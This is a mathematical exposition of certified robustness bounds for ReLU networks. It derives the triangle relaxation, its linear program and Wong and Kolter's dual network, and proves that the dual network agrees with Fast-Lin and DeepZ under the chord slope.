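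Training a network to have good interval bounds can reverse the order. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that intervals certify such networks almost as well as the best linear relaxation does. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN often gives looser bounds than intervals on these networks, so the general claim fails for CROWN as well as for Fast-Lin, and on trained networks as well as constructed ones.

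Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of lines. Interval arithmetic is also a linear-bound method, with horizontal lines at 0 and $u$ for an unstable neuron. Lyu and colleagues prove that linear bounds with suitably chosen lines are never looser than intervals, and $g$ shows that the parallel pair is not a suitable choice. Jovanović and colleagues can prove a strict order for only a few pairs of relaxations. One of these relaxations is hBox, which uses interval bounds for unstable ReLUs but keeps everything else linear. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) lists hBox as the only relaxation in its comparison that is strictly tighter than intervals.

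Since both methods are sound, a verifier can run both and keep the larger lower bound for each rival. In the running example, Fast-Lin alone certifies the prediction up to a radius of 0.5, where its bound on $g$ fails, and intervals alone certify it up to 0.625, where their bound on $h$ fails. Using intervals for $g$ and Fast-Lin for $h$ raises the certified radius to $5/6$, compared with a true radius of 1.25. The extra interval pass adds almost no computation.

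Combining the two methods inside the hidden layers is also sound, but narrower pre-activation bounds do not always give a tighter Fast-Lin output bound. In the one-input example at $\varepsilon=0.8$, the exact pre-activation range $[-1.3,0.3]$ gives a lower bound of $-0.00375$, while the looser range $[-1.5,0.5]$ gives 0.015, which certifies the prediction.

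## The convex outer bound, its linear program and the dual network

Fast-Lin fixes one pair of parallel bounding lines for each unstable neuron before it minimises anything. Wong and Kolter use a tighter relaxation of each neuron and write the worst-margin problem as a linear program. They give up tightness only at the end, when they bound the program's optimal value instead of solving the program.

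### The set of reachable outputs

Wong and Kolter's derivation begins with the set of all score vectors that the network can produce on the ball, which they call the adversarial polytope:

$$\mathcal Z_\varepsilon(x_0)=\{f(x):\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A rival can overtake the predicted class on the ball exactly when this set contains a point where the rival's score is at least as high. For a ReLU network, the set is a union of flat-sided pieces, one for each pattern of on and off neurons. The union is usually not convex, meaning it does not contain every straight segment between two of its points. Finding the exact minimum margin over it is the NP-hard problem from the first section.

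Wong and Kolter therefore enclose the reachable set in a larger convex set $\tilde{\mathcal Z}_\varepsilon(x_0)$, the convex outer bound. If no point in the larger set favours a rival, no reachable output does either. If some point does, it may lie outside the reachable set, so we still don't know whether any reachable output favours a rival.

In the running example, the margins are $g=0.5+S$ and $h=2.5-S$, where $S=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$. On the ball of radius 1, $S$ takes every value from 0 to 2, so the reachable pairs $(g,h)$ form the segment from $(0.5,2.5)$ to $(2.5,0.5)$. The convex outer bound lets $S$ rise to 3, which extends the segment to $(3.5,-0.5)$, where $h$ is negative.

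The outer bound is loose because its construction relaxes each neuron separately, not because it is convex. In this example, the reachable set is already convex. In general, a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so the exact hull of the reachable outputs would give exact margins.

### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $\phi$, the construction replaces the equation $\phi=\sigma(z)$ with three inequalities:

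$$\phi\ge 0,\qquad \phi\ge z,\qquad (u-l)\,\phi-u\,z\le -u\,l .$$

The third is the chord, $\phi\le d(z-l)$ with $d=u/(u-l)$. The three together describe a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. They also keep $z$ between $l$ and $u$ without a separate constraint, because $0\le d(z-l)$ implies $z\ge l$ and $z\le d(z-l)$ implies $z\le u$.

Fast-Lin has the same upper line but replaces the two lower lines with one. Its region is a parallelogram of area $u|l|$, twice that of the triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the convex hull of the neuron's graph over $[l,u]$, so no convex region for a single neuron can be smaller.

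Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used this relaxation, with the same three inequalities, in a complete verifier called Planet. Planet uses a solver for logical formulas to assign neurons to on or off, and a linear program to check whether the partial assignment is still possible. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, the search can discard every completion of that assignment. Wong and Kolter (2018) use the relaxation without the search, which makes their method incomplete but avoids the exponential number of cases.

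The triangle also follows from an exact description of the ReLU. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, write each neuron with a variable $\delta$ that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

$$\phi\ge 0,\quad \phi\ge z,\quad \phi\le u\,\delta,\quad \phi\le z-l\,(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $\delta=0$ these constraints force $\phi=0$, and with $\delta=1$ they force $\phi=z$. A linear program whose variables include such 0/1 choices is a mixed-integer program, and solving it gives the exact minimum margin. Now let $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint requires $\delta\ge\phi/u$, and the fourth requires $\delta\le 1-(\phi-z)/(-l)$. A suitable $\delta$ exists only if

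$$\frac{\phi}{u}\le 1-\frac{\phi-z}{-l},$$

and multiplying by $-ul$, which is positive, turns this into $(u-l)\phi-uz\le -ul$, the chord. The relaxed linear program is therefore the exact mixed-integer program with fractional on/off choices allowed.

### The linear program for the margin

As before, let the last layer compute the margin against one rival, so that $z^{(m)}$ is a single number. The program is

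$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & z^{(m)}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1}+b^{(k)}, && k=1,\dots,m,\\
& x_0-\varepsilon\le\phi_0\le x_0+\varepsilon,\\
& \phi_{k,r}=0 && \text{if neuron } r \text{ is always off},\\
& \phi_{k,r}=z^{(k)}_r && \text{if it is always on},\\
& \text{the three triangle inequalities} && \text{if it is unstable}.
\end{aligned}$$

The variables are the input coordinates and the values before and after every ReLU. Any input in the ball, together with the values it produces in the network, satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum margin. It can be lower because the program also allows combinations of neuron outputs that no input produces.

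For $g$, the inequalities $\phi\ge 0$ give a minimum of 0.5, which is exact. For $h$, the two chords give

$$\phi_1+\phi_2\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1=x_1+2\le 3,$$

so the minimum is $2.5-3=-0.5$. The program attains it at $x=(1,0)$ by setting both neuron outputs to 1.5, although the real network outputs 1 from each and has a margin of 0.5 there. An exact solution of the linear program thus certifies the prediction against the first rival but not against the second.

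The linear program can be exact even when a margin depends on upper lines. Bunel and colleagues give the example of a network with output $-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(-x_1-x_2)$ and both inputs in $[-2,2]$, where the task is to prove that the output stays above $-5$. Both pre-activations range over $[-4,4]$. The two upper lines sum to 4 for every input, so the linear program gives a lower bound of $-4$, which the network attains at $(2,2)$. Interval arithmetic gives $-8$, which is too low to prove that the output stays above $-5$.

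Other norms change only the constraint on $\phi_0$. An $\ell_1$ ball has flat sides, so the problem remains a linear program. An $\ell_2$ ball makes the constraint quadratic, so Weng and colleagues had to use a solver for quadratically constrained programs in their comparison.

### The last-layer LP and the full LP

Constructing the triangles requires the limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. The methods that solve linear programs come in two variants, which get these limits from different sources and differ greatly in how much computation they require.

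The last-layer LP takes the hidden-layer bounds from a fast method and solves a linear program only for the margin. Weng and colleagues call this variant LP and take the hidden bounds from Fast-Lin. Salman and colleagues call it LP-LAST and take them from Wong and Kolter's algorithm. The full LP, which Weng and colleagues call LP-Full and Salman and colleagues call LP-ALL, also solves linear programs for the hidden neurons. It minimises and then maximises each neuron's pre-activation, subject to the constraints of the earlier layers. Programs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel, but they need the bounds from the previous layer first.

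With $K$ classes and $N$ hidden neurons, certifying one input at one radius takes $K-1$ programs for the last-layer LP and $2N+K-1$ for the full LP. The convolutional network that Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST has 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons in its three hidden layers, or 4,804 in total, so the last-layer LP takes 9 programs per image and the full LP takes 9,617. The first layer's bounds have an exact closed form, so an implementation can skip that layer's programs and solve 3,345. Salman and colleagues estimate roughly one program per neuron, but the procedure they describe solves two per neuron. A binary search for the certified radius solves all the programs again at every trial radius, and Weng and colleagues allowed up to 15 trial radii.

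The extra programs can change the verdict. Take the neuron from the previous section with pre-activation $z=S-1$, and let the margin be $1.8+x_1-\sigma(z)$, where always-on neurons carry $x_1$ through the layers unchanged. Fast-Lin bounds $z$ by $[-2,2]$. The chord is then $(z+2)/2$, and since $z\le x_1+1$, the last-layer LP gives

$$\min_{x_1}\;1.8+x_1-\frac{x_1+3}{2}=-0.2,\qquad\text{at } x_1=-1 .$$

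The full LP first bounds $z$ to $[-1,2]$, because neither ReLU output can be negative. The chord becomes $\tfrac23(z+1)$, and the LP minimum rises to $1.8-\tfrac53\approx 0.13$, which is below the true minimum of 0.8 but enough to certify the prediction.

Ehlers tightened bounds in a third way. He began with interval arithmetic on the whole network, then minimised and maximised every node's value by linear programming, and could repeat this step with the resulting tighter triangles. His programs also included the specification, which describes the counterexample the verifier is looking for. This tightens the limits further, but they then hold only for inputs that would be counterexamples, so they are not pre-activation bounds for the whole ball. They are still enough to prove that no counterexample exists.

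### Any feasible dual point gives a valid bound

We can bound the program's minimum without solving the program, by adding up some of the constraints so that their sum limits the objective. For $h$, adding the two chords and the constraint $x_1\le 1$ gave $\phi_1+\phi_2\le 3$ above, and hence $h\ge -0.5$. Anyone can check this bound without knowing how the constraints were chosen.

The dual problem makes this search systematic. We write each inequality constraint as "some expression is at most 0" and give it a multiplier that is zero or positive. Equality constraints get multipliers of either sign. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each multiplier times its expression. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at most the objective. Its unconstrained minimum over the variables is therefore at most the minimum of the original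 program, a result called weak duality.

The Lagrangian is linear in the variables, so its minimum is minus infinity whenever an unconstrained variable has a nonzero coefficient. Most multipliers therefore give a useless bound. A dual feasible point is a choice of multipliers with the correct signs that makes every coefficient zero. The Lagrangian is then a constant, which is a valid lower bound on the margin.

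The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the largest constant. For a linear program with a finite minimum, that constant equals the minimum. Salman and colleagues note that an optimiser working on the dual can stop at any time and still return a lower bound. Stopping a solver early on the original program does not guarantee a lower bound, because a feasible point that is not optimal gives a value above the minimum.

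### The backward pass as a dual feasible point

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 gives a formula that produces dual feasible points directly, by a backward pass through the network. The derivation assigns these multipliers:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $z^{(k)}-W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1}-b^{(k)}=0$ | $\nu^{(k)}$, either sign |
| $\phi_0-x_0-\varepsilon\le 0$ | $\xi^+\ge 0$ |
| $x_0-\varepsilon-\phi_0\le 0$ | $\xi^-\ge 0$ |
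| $-\phi\le 0$, for an unstable neuron | $\mu\ge 0$ |
| $z-\phi\le 0$, for an unstable neuron | $\tau\ge 0$ |
| $(u-l)\phi-uz+ul\le 0$, for an unstable neuron | $\lambda\ge 0$ |

The symbols $\nu$ and $\mu$ follow Wong and Kolter and have different meanings from those in the Fast-Lin formula. It helps to name the product

$$\hat\nu^{(k)}=\bigl(W^{(k+1)}\bigr)^\top\nu^{(k+1)},\qquad k=m-1,\dots,0 .$$

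Setting the coefficient of each variable to zero then gives one condition at a time.

- The margin $z^{(m)}$ has coefficient $1+\nu^{(m)}$, so $\nu^{(m)}=-1$.
- The input $\phi_0$ requires $\xi^+-\xi^-=\hat\nu^{(0)}$.
- A neuron that is always on has $\phi=z$, which requires $\nu=\hat\nu$.
- A neuron that is always off has $\phi=0$, and its free pre-activation requires $\nu=0$.
- An unstable neuron has separate conditions for $\phi$ and $z$:

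$$(u-l)\lambda-\mu-\tau=\hat\nu,\qquad \nu=u\lambda-\tau .$$

Wong and Kolter write $\mu$ where the last equation should have $\tau$. The error does not affect the theorem, because the next steps split a single total freely between the two multipliers.

After these conditions hold, the constant left in the Lagrangian is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nu^{(k)\top}b^{(k)}-x_0^\top\hat\nu^{(0)}-\varepsilon\sum_i(\xi^+_i+\xi^-_i)+\sum_{\text{unstable}}u\,l\,\lambda .$$

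The difference between the multipliers $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ is fixed, and the sum of their entries reduces the bound, so both should be as small as possible. The best choice sets $\xi^+$ to the positive part of $\hat\nu^{(0)}$ and $\xi^-$ to the absolute value of its negative part, so their entries sum to $\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1$.

For the unstable neurons, Wong and Kolter use complementary slackness, the rule that at an optimum a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. The multiplier $\lambda$ belongs to the upper line, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ belong to the two lower lines. Between $l$ and $u$, a point of the triangle cannot lie on the upper line and on a lower line at once, so either $\lambda$ or $\mu+\tau$ must be zero. Write $[y]_+=\max(y,0)$ and $[y]_-=\max(-y,0)$. The first condition then splits by sign:

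$$\lambda=\frac{[\hat\nu]_+}{u-l},\qquad \mu+\tau=[\hat\nu]_- .$$

How $\mu$ and $\tau$ share their total remains open. Let $\tau=\alpha[\hat\nu]_-$ and $\mu=(1-\alpha)[\hat\nu]_-$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding the constraints $\phi\ge z$ and $\phi\ge 0$ in these proportions gives $\phi\ge\alpha z$, so $\alpha$ is the lower slope, the slope of a line through the origin that bounds the ReLU from below. Substituting into $\nu=u\lambda-\tau$ gives the rule for an unstable neuron:

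$$\nu=\frac{u}{u-l}\,[\hat\nu]_+-\alpha\,[\hat\nu]_- .$$

This is a leaky ReLU, a function with one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The computation starts from $\nu^{(m)}=-1$ and alternates between multiplying by a transposed weight matrix and applying this function. Wong and Kolter call the whole computation the dual network. It closely resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradient, which multiplies by the same transposed matrices and, at each neuron, by 1 if the neuron is on or 0 if it is off.

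Since $u\,l\,\lambda=l\,[\nu]_+$, the bound is

$$J=-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nu^{(k)\top}b^{(k)}-x_0^\top\hat\nu^{(0)}-\varepsilon\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\ \sum_{r\text{ unstable}}l^{(k)}_r\,[\nu^{(k)}_r]_+ .$$

For an $\ell_p$ ball, the norm $\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1$ becomes $\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_q$, with $q$ defined as before. The last sum is never positive, because $l$ is negative for every unstable neuron.

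Every choice of $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ gives multipliers with the correct signs that satisfy all the conditions, so $J$ is a valid lower bound regardless of the complementarity argument. The argument matters only for the stronger part of the theorem, that maximising $J$ over $\alpha$ solves the dual exactly. The argument has an exception at the corners $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, where the upper line meets a lower line and $\lambda$ and $\mu+\tau$ can both be positive.

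For example, the neuron with $z=S-1$ has the exact range $[-1,1]$. Suppose a complete verifier has supplied these bounds, and let the margin be $1.5-\sigma(z)$. The chord gives $\phi\le(z+1)/2$, and combining this with $z\le\phi$ gives $\phi\le 1$, so the linear program's minimum is 0.5. The dual network gives 0. Every $\hat\nu$ on an unstable neuron is positive, so the choice of $\alpha$ does not affect this bound. The optimal multipliers are $\lambda=\tau=1$, a combination that the complementarity step excludes. The exception disappears when the hidden bounds come from the dual network itself, because the constraints on earlier layers then already keep each pre-activation within its limits. In that case, the best $\alpha$ recovers the linear program's value.

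### The fixed slope and the argument for it

Wong and Kolter set $\alpha$ to the chord slope, $u/(u-l)$, for every unstable neuron instead of searching over $\alpha$. Both slopes of the leaky ReLU are then equal, so the backward pass becomes linear.

With this choice, the dual network for $h$ starts from $\nu^{(2)}=-1$. Both output weights are $-1$, so $\hat\nu^{(1)}=(1,1)$, $\nu^{(1)}=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $\hat\nu^{(0)}=(1,0)$. With $l=-2$ for both neurons,

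$$J=2.5-1-2\cdot\tfrac12-2\cdot\tfrac12=-0.5 .$$

For $g$ the output weights are $+1$, so $\hat\nu^{(1)}=(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha$ matters. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the pass gives $\nu^{(1)}=(-\alpha_1,-\alpha_2)$ and $\hat\nu^{(0)}=(-\alpha_1-\alpha_2,\,-\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, and therefore

$$J=0.5-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)-|\alpha_1-\alpha_2|=0.5-2\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2).$$

The fixed choice $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\tfrac12$ gives $-0.5$.

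| Margin at $\varepsilon=1$ | Dual network, fixed $\alpha$ | Linear program | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| $h$ | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ |

For $h$, the dual network computes the exact value of the linear program, so the whole loss comes from the triangles. For $g$, the whole loss comes from the choice of dual point, because the triangles cause none.

Appendix A.3 of Wong and Kolter's paper defends the fixed slope with conjugate functions. The conjugate of a region gives the largest value that a linear function reaches on it, as a function of the coefficients. Once the multipliers $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$ are given, the Lagrangian separates into one small problem per neuron: minimise $\nu z-\hat\nu\phi$ over the triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the neuron contributes

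$$\min\{\,0,\ l\,\nu,\ u(\nu-\hat\nu)\,\}$$

to the bound. The three terms belong to the corners $(0,0)$, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$.

If $\hat\nu$ is positive, the contribution is largest where the last two terms are equal. Solving $l\nu=u(\nu-\hat\nu)$ gives $\nu=\frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$, which is why the chord slope appears in the dual network for positive $\hat\nu$. If $\hat\nu$ is negative and $\nu=\alpha\hat\nu$, the last two terms are both at least zero for every $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$, so the neuron contributes 0.

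The appendix contains a stronger claim, that $u/(u-l)$ is the "largest choice of $\alpha$ which does not increase the bound". The bound here is an upper bound on the conjugate, which $J$ subtracts. The stated reason is that a larger slope would add a positive term. But the formula in the appendix takes the positive part of the whole expression, and for negative $\hat\nu$ that expression stays at or below zero until $\alpha$ exceeds 1, so the threshold is 1 rather than the chord slope.

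The argument thus shows that the fixed slope, like every other slope in the allowed range, loses nothing at the neuron itself. The fixed slope still may not give the best bound, because the slope also affects $J$ through the earlier layers. There, $\nu^{(k)}$ determines $\hat\nu^{(k-1)}$ and everything computed after it, down to the norm at the input. For $g$, the best choice is $\alpha=0$ for both neurons, which raises $J$ from $-0.5$ to 0.5, the value of the linear program.

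Linearity is the better reason for the fixed slope. It means that changing the sign of the starting value changes the sign of every $\nu$, so one pass gives both a lower and an upper bound. Fast-Lin's parallel lines bring the same saving. Weng and colleagues say they use the chord slope for both lines because it is computationally efficient, and they refer readers to Appendix A.3 for a different justification.

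### Algorithm 1: bounds for the hidden layers

The formula for $J$ assumes known limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. Like Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 finds these limits layer by layer, applying the output formula to each hidden neuron. It saves intermediate results so it does not restart the backward pass for each layer.

It carries three kinds of stored quantity forward:

- $V_0$, a matrix with one row per input coordinate, which records how each coordinate affects the current layer in the linear network;
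- $V_j$, a matrix with one row per unstable neuron of layer $j$, which records how that neuron affects the current layer;
- $\beta_j$, a row vector that holds the contribution of layer $j$'s biases.

The algorithm starts with $V_0=W^{(1)\top}$ and $\beta_1=b^{(1)\top}$, which give exact bounds for the first layer. It then moves from layer $k$ to layer $k+1$ in four steps.

1. Use the bounds of layer $k$ to form the diagonal slope matrix $D^{(k)}$, defined as in Fast-Lin.
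2. Multiply every stored quantity on the right by $D^{(k)}W^{(k+1)\top}$.
3. Create $V_k$ from the rows of $D^{(k)}W^{(k+1)\top}$ that belong to unstable neurons, and set $\beta_{k+1}=b^{(k+1)\top}$.
4. Compute the new bounds, where $\|V_0\|_{1,:}$ is the vector of the $\ell_1$ norms of the columns of $V_0$:

$$l^{(k+1)}=x_0^\top V_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}\beta_j-\varepsilon\|V_0\|_{1,:}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{r\text{ unstable}}l^{(j)}_r\,[-(V_j)_{r,:}]_+ ,$$

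$$u^{(k+1)}=x_0^\top V_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}\beta_j+\varepsilon\|V_0\|_{1,:}-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{r\text{ unstable}}l^{(j)}_r\,[(V_j)_{r,:}]_+ .$$

In the network with $z=S-1$, both first-layer neurons have $l=-2$, $u=2$ and slope $\tfrac12$. One step gives $V_0=(1,0)^\top$ and $V_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)^\top$, and the biases sum to $-1$. Since $V_1$ has no negative entries, the lower bound is $-1-1=-2$. The upper bound is $-1+1+2\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac12=2$.

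Wong and Kolter identify two steps that dominate the computation. Updating $V_0$ amounts to passing an identity matrix forward through the linear network, which takes one pass for each input coordinate, or 784 passes for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Updating the matrices $V_j$ adds one pass for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer. The "single backward pass" in the paper's introduction therefore refers only to bounding a margin once the hidden bounds are known.

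The time for the first computation depends on the size of the input and does not shrink when most neurons are stable. Wong and Kolter call this computation completely infeasible for problems such as ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, and suggest reducing the input's dimension with a narrow early layer or random projections. The time for the second computation depends on the network, the image and the radius. In their MNIST network, which they trained to have good dual bounds, few neurons in any of the three hidden layers were unstable, and about 90% of the third layer was always off. Each unstable neuron adds a pass to the computation and a negative term to $J$, so having few of them makes the bound faster to compute and tighter.

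Wong and Kolter find a certified radius by increasing $\varepsilon$ with Newton's method until the bound reaches zero, which they report takes five or six steps per image. With the fixed slope, the certificate is not always monotone in $\varepsilon$, although they state that it is. On the one-input margin from the previous section, the dual network gives the same values as Fast-Lin, so it also fails at $\varepsilon=0.8$ and succeeds at $\varepsilon=1$. Newton's method can therefore stop short of the largest certifiable radius, just as binary search can.

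## Why the two methods compute the same bounds

Fast-Lin and the dual network with its fixed slope have given the same bound on every example so far. We can prove that they agree on every ReLU network by matching their formulas term by term.

### Matching the terms

Let the margin be the only output, so that each $A^{(k)}$ is a single row and each $H^{(k)}$ a single column, and suppose for now that both methods start from the same pre-activation bounds. When $\alpha$ equals the chord slope $d$, the dual network's rule for an unstable neuron becomes $\nu=d\,\hat\nu$. Its factors for all neurons, stable and unstable, are then the diagonal entries of Fast-Lin's $D^{(k)}$, so

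$$\nu^{(k-1)}=D^{(k-1)}\bigl(W^{(k)}\bigr)^\top\nu^{(k)},\qquad \nu^{(m)}=-1 .$$

Transposing Fast-Lin's recursion $A^{(k-1)}=A^{(k)}W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}$ gives the same rule with a starting value of $+1$. Therefore

$$A^{(k)}=-\nu^{(k)\top}\quad(1\le k\le m-1),\qquad A^{(0)}=-\hat\nu^{(0)\top}.$$

The minus sign comes from the way Wong and Kolter write the constraints in the Lagrangian. Substituting these identities into the two lower bounds pairs off their terms:

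| Part of the bound | Fast-Lin | Dual network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network at $x_0$ | $A^{(0)}x_0+b^{(m)}+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}b^{(k)}$ | $-x_0^\top\hat\nu^{(0)}-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nu^{(k)\top}b^{(k)}$ |
| Input perturbation | $-\varepsilon\lVert A^{(0)}\rVert_q$ | $-\varepsilon\lVert\hat\nu^{(0)}\rVert_q$ |
| Neurons on their upper line | $-\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}H^{(k)}$ | $\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\sum_{r\text{ unstable}}l^{(k)}_r[\nu^{(k)}_r]_+$ |

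In the last row, $H$ contains $l$ for the unstable neurons with a negative coefficient in $A$. Those are the unstable neurons with positive $\nu$, and for them $-A\,l=\nu\,l$. All other neurons contribute zero on both sides.

The upper bound works the same way. Starting the dual network from $+1$ bounds the negative of the margin from below and reverses the sign of every $\nu$. The terms $l\,[\nu]_+$ are then nonzero only for neurons with positive coefficients in $A$, which are the ones that $T$ marks.

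The hidden-layer bounds also agree, by induction on the layers. Both methods compute the exact range of each first-layer pre-activation. If they agree on all bounds up to layer $k$, they have the same matrices $D$ up to that layer. The same argument, with each neuron of layer $k+1$ treated as an output, then shows that they agree there too. In Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, even the signs match: $V_0$ is the transpose of $A^{(0)}$, each $V_j$ holds the unstable rows of the transpose of $A^{(j)}$, and each $\beta_j$ is the transpose of $A^{(j)}b^{(j)}$.

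The examples confirm the match. The third margin below comes from the network with two hidden layers, where $z=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)-1$.

| Margin at $\varepsilon=1$ | $A^{(1)}$ | $\nu^{(1)}$ | Value at $x_0$ | Input term | Upper-line term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ | 0.5 | $-1$ | 0 | $-0.5$ |
| $h$ | $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 2.5 | $-1$ | $-2$ | $-0.5$ |
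| $1.5-\sigma(z)$ | $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | 2 | $-0.5$ | $-2$ | $-0.5$ |

The two methods would give the same bound for $h$ at any $\alpha$, because that bound uses only upper lines. The bound for $g$ uses only lower lines, so whether the methods agree on it depends on the choice of slope.

### Coincidence or duality

Linear programming duality explains most of the match between the two methods, so the match is not much of a coincidence. Weng and colleagues, who reported it, write that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layer bounds under particular choices of lines in one and dual variables in the other. They also call the frameworks "entirely different", which fits the derivations, since the explicit method substitutes inequalities into the network, while Wong and Kolter construct multipliers for a linear program.

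In the expression that Fast-Lin bounds from below, let the output $\phi$ of an unstable neuron have coefficient $w$. If $w$ is negative, Fast-Lin replaces $\phi$ with the chord, which is equivalent to adding the triangle constraint $(u-l)\phi-uz+ul\le 0$ with weight $|w|/(u-l)$. If $w$ is positive, Fast-Lin replaces $\phi$ with $dz$, which is equivalent to adding $z-\phi\le 0$ with weight $dw$ and $-\phi\le 0$ with weight $(1-d)w$. Since $w=-\hat\nu$, these weights are the dual network's multipliers $\lambda$, $\tau$ and $\mu$ at $\alpha=d$. Every run of Fast-Lin therefore produces a dual feasible point of Wong and Kolter's linear program, although Weng and colleagues never write down the dual.

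Duality does not determine the slope, but both papers use the chord slope because one backward computation then gives both the upper and the lower bounds.

Salman and colleagues derive both methods from one relaxed problem in which each neuron has one upper and one lower line. In the primal, they substitute the lines backwards, as Fast-Lin does, and in the dual they set the multipliers in a single backward pass. When the upper line is the chord and the lower line has slope $\alpha$, this backward pass is Wong and Kolter's algorithm. If $\alpha$ is also the chord's slope, the pass gives Fast-Lin as well. They call both procedures greedy because each sets a neuron's line without regard to the other neurons.

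This account explains the match better than "coincidentally" does, but readers may take "greedy" to mean that the procedure always misses the optimum. It reaches the exact optimum of the parallel-line relaxation, because the adversaries that Zhu and colleagues describe act independently. Fixing $\alpha$ in the dual corresponds to replacing the triangle relaxation's two lower constraints with their weighted sum, $\phi\ge dz$, which turns the triangle into Fast-Lin's parallelogram. Both methods therefore compute the exact optimum of the looser, parallelogram linear program, which is a lower bound on the optimum of the tighter, triangle one.

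### Bounding a linear program without solving it

Descriptions of Wong and Kolter's method often say that it solves linear programs. An appendix to *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) shows how this reading can arise. It calls the minimisation over the convex outer bound "the problem they solved", then uses the closed-form dual solution from Theorem 1. The appendix shows that Wong and Kolter's solution gives a starting point, with exactly the same bound, for a different dual problem. That problem comes from making two copies of each layer's values and requiring the copies to be equal.

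Salman and colleagues call Wong and Kolter's algorithm LP-GREEDY, which may add to the confusion because Wong and Kolter state that they avoid "any actual linear programming solvers". They did solve the linear program exactly on their MNIST network, but only to check how close the dual bound came. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) describes the method more accurately, as taking the dual of Ehlers's linear program and transforming it into a computation like backpropagation.

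Only the last-layer LP and the full LP call a solver. Because Fast-Lin and Algorithm 1 give equal hidden-layer bounds, the experiments of Weng et al. and Salman et al. test the same last-layer LP under different names.

### DeepZ, Neurify and the order of the papers

Wong and Kolter posted their paper in November 2017, and Weng and colleagues cited it in their own paper in April 2018. Neurify and DeepZ, which also use equal-slope lines, appeared in September and December of that year. Salman and colleagues published a common derivation of these methods in February 2019.

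DeepZ, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, represents each neuron's value as an affine function of noise symbols, variables that each range over $[-1,1]$. The set of joint values that these functions can take is called a zonotope. The input coordinates supply the first noise symbols, and each unstable neuron adds a new one, $\eta$:

$$\phi=d\,z+\frac{d\,|l|}{2}\,(1+\eta).$$

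As $\eta$ runs from $-1$ to 1, $\phi$ moves from Fast-Lin's lower line to its upper line. Singh and colleagues give another reason for using the chord slope $d$. A parallelogram with sides of slope $\lambda$ that contains the ReLU's graph has an area of at least $(1-\lambda)\,u\,(u-l)$ when $\lambda\le d$ and at least $\lambda\,|l|\,(u-l)$ when $\lambda\ge d$. The first expression falls as $\lambda$ grows and the second rises, so the area is smallest at $\lambda=d$.

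*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) states as a proposition that the smallest box containing DeepZ's zonotope at any layer is exactly the box given by Wong and Kolter's bounds for that layer. This follows from the quantities in Algorithm 1. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, multiplying the rows of $V_0$ by $\varepsilon$ gives the coefficients of the input's noise symbols, and multiplying each row of $V_j$ by $|l|/2$ gives the coefficients of the symbol that the corresponding unstable neuron adds. The zonotope holds more information than the box because it also captures that neurons sharing noise symbols cannot vary independently. The paper uses this extra information to tighten a different dual bound.

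Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. But the bounds are identical only in exact arithmetic. DeepZ rounds its coefficients outward so that its certificates stay valid despite floating-point errors, and Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin does not guarantee this.

*SoK* ranks Wong and Kolter's method level with polyhedra methods such as CROWN and slightly above zonotopes. This ranking fits the dual network when $\alpha$ is left free, but the equivalence with DeepZ shows that with the fixed slope, the dual network is exactly as tight as the zonotope.

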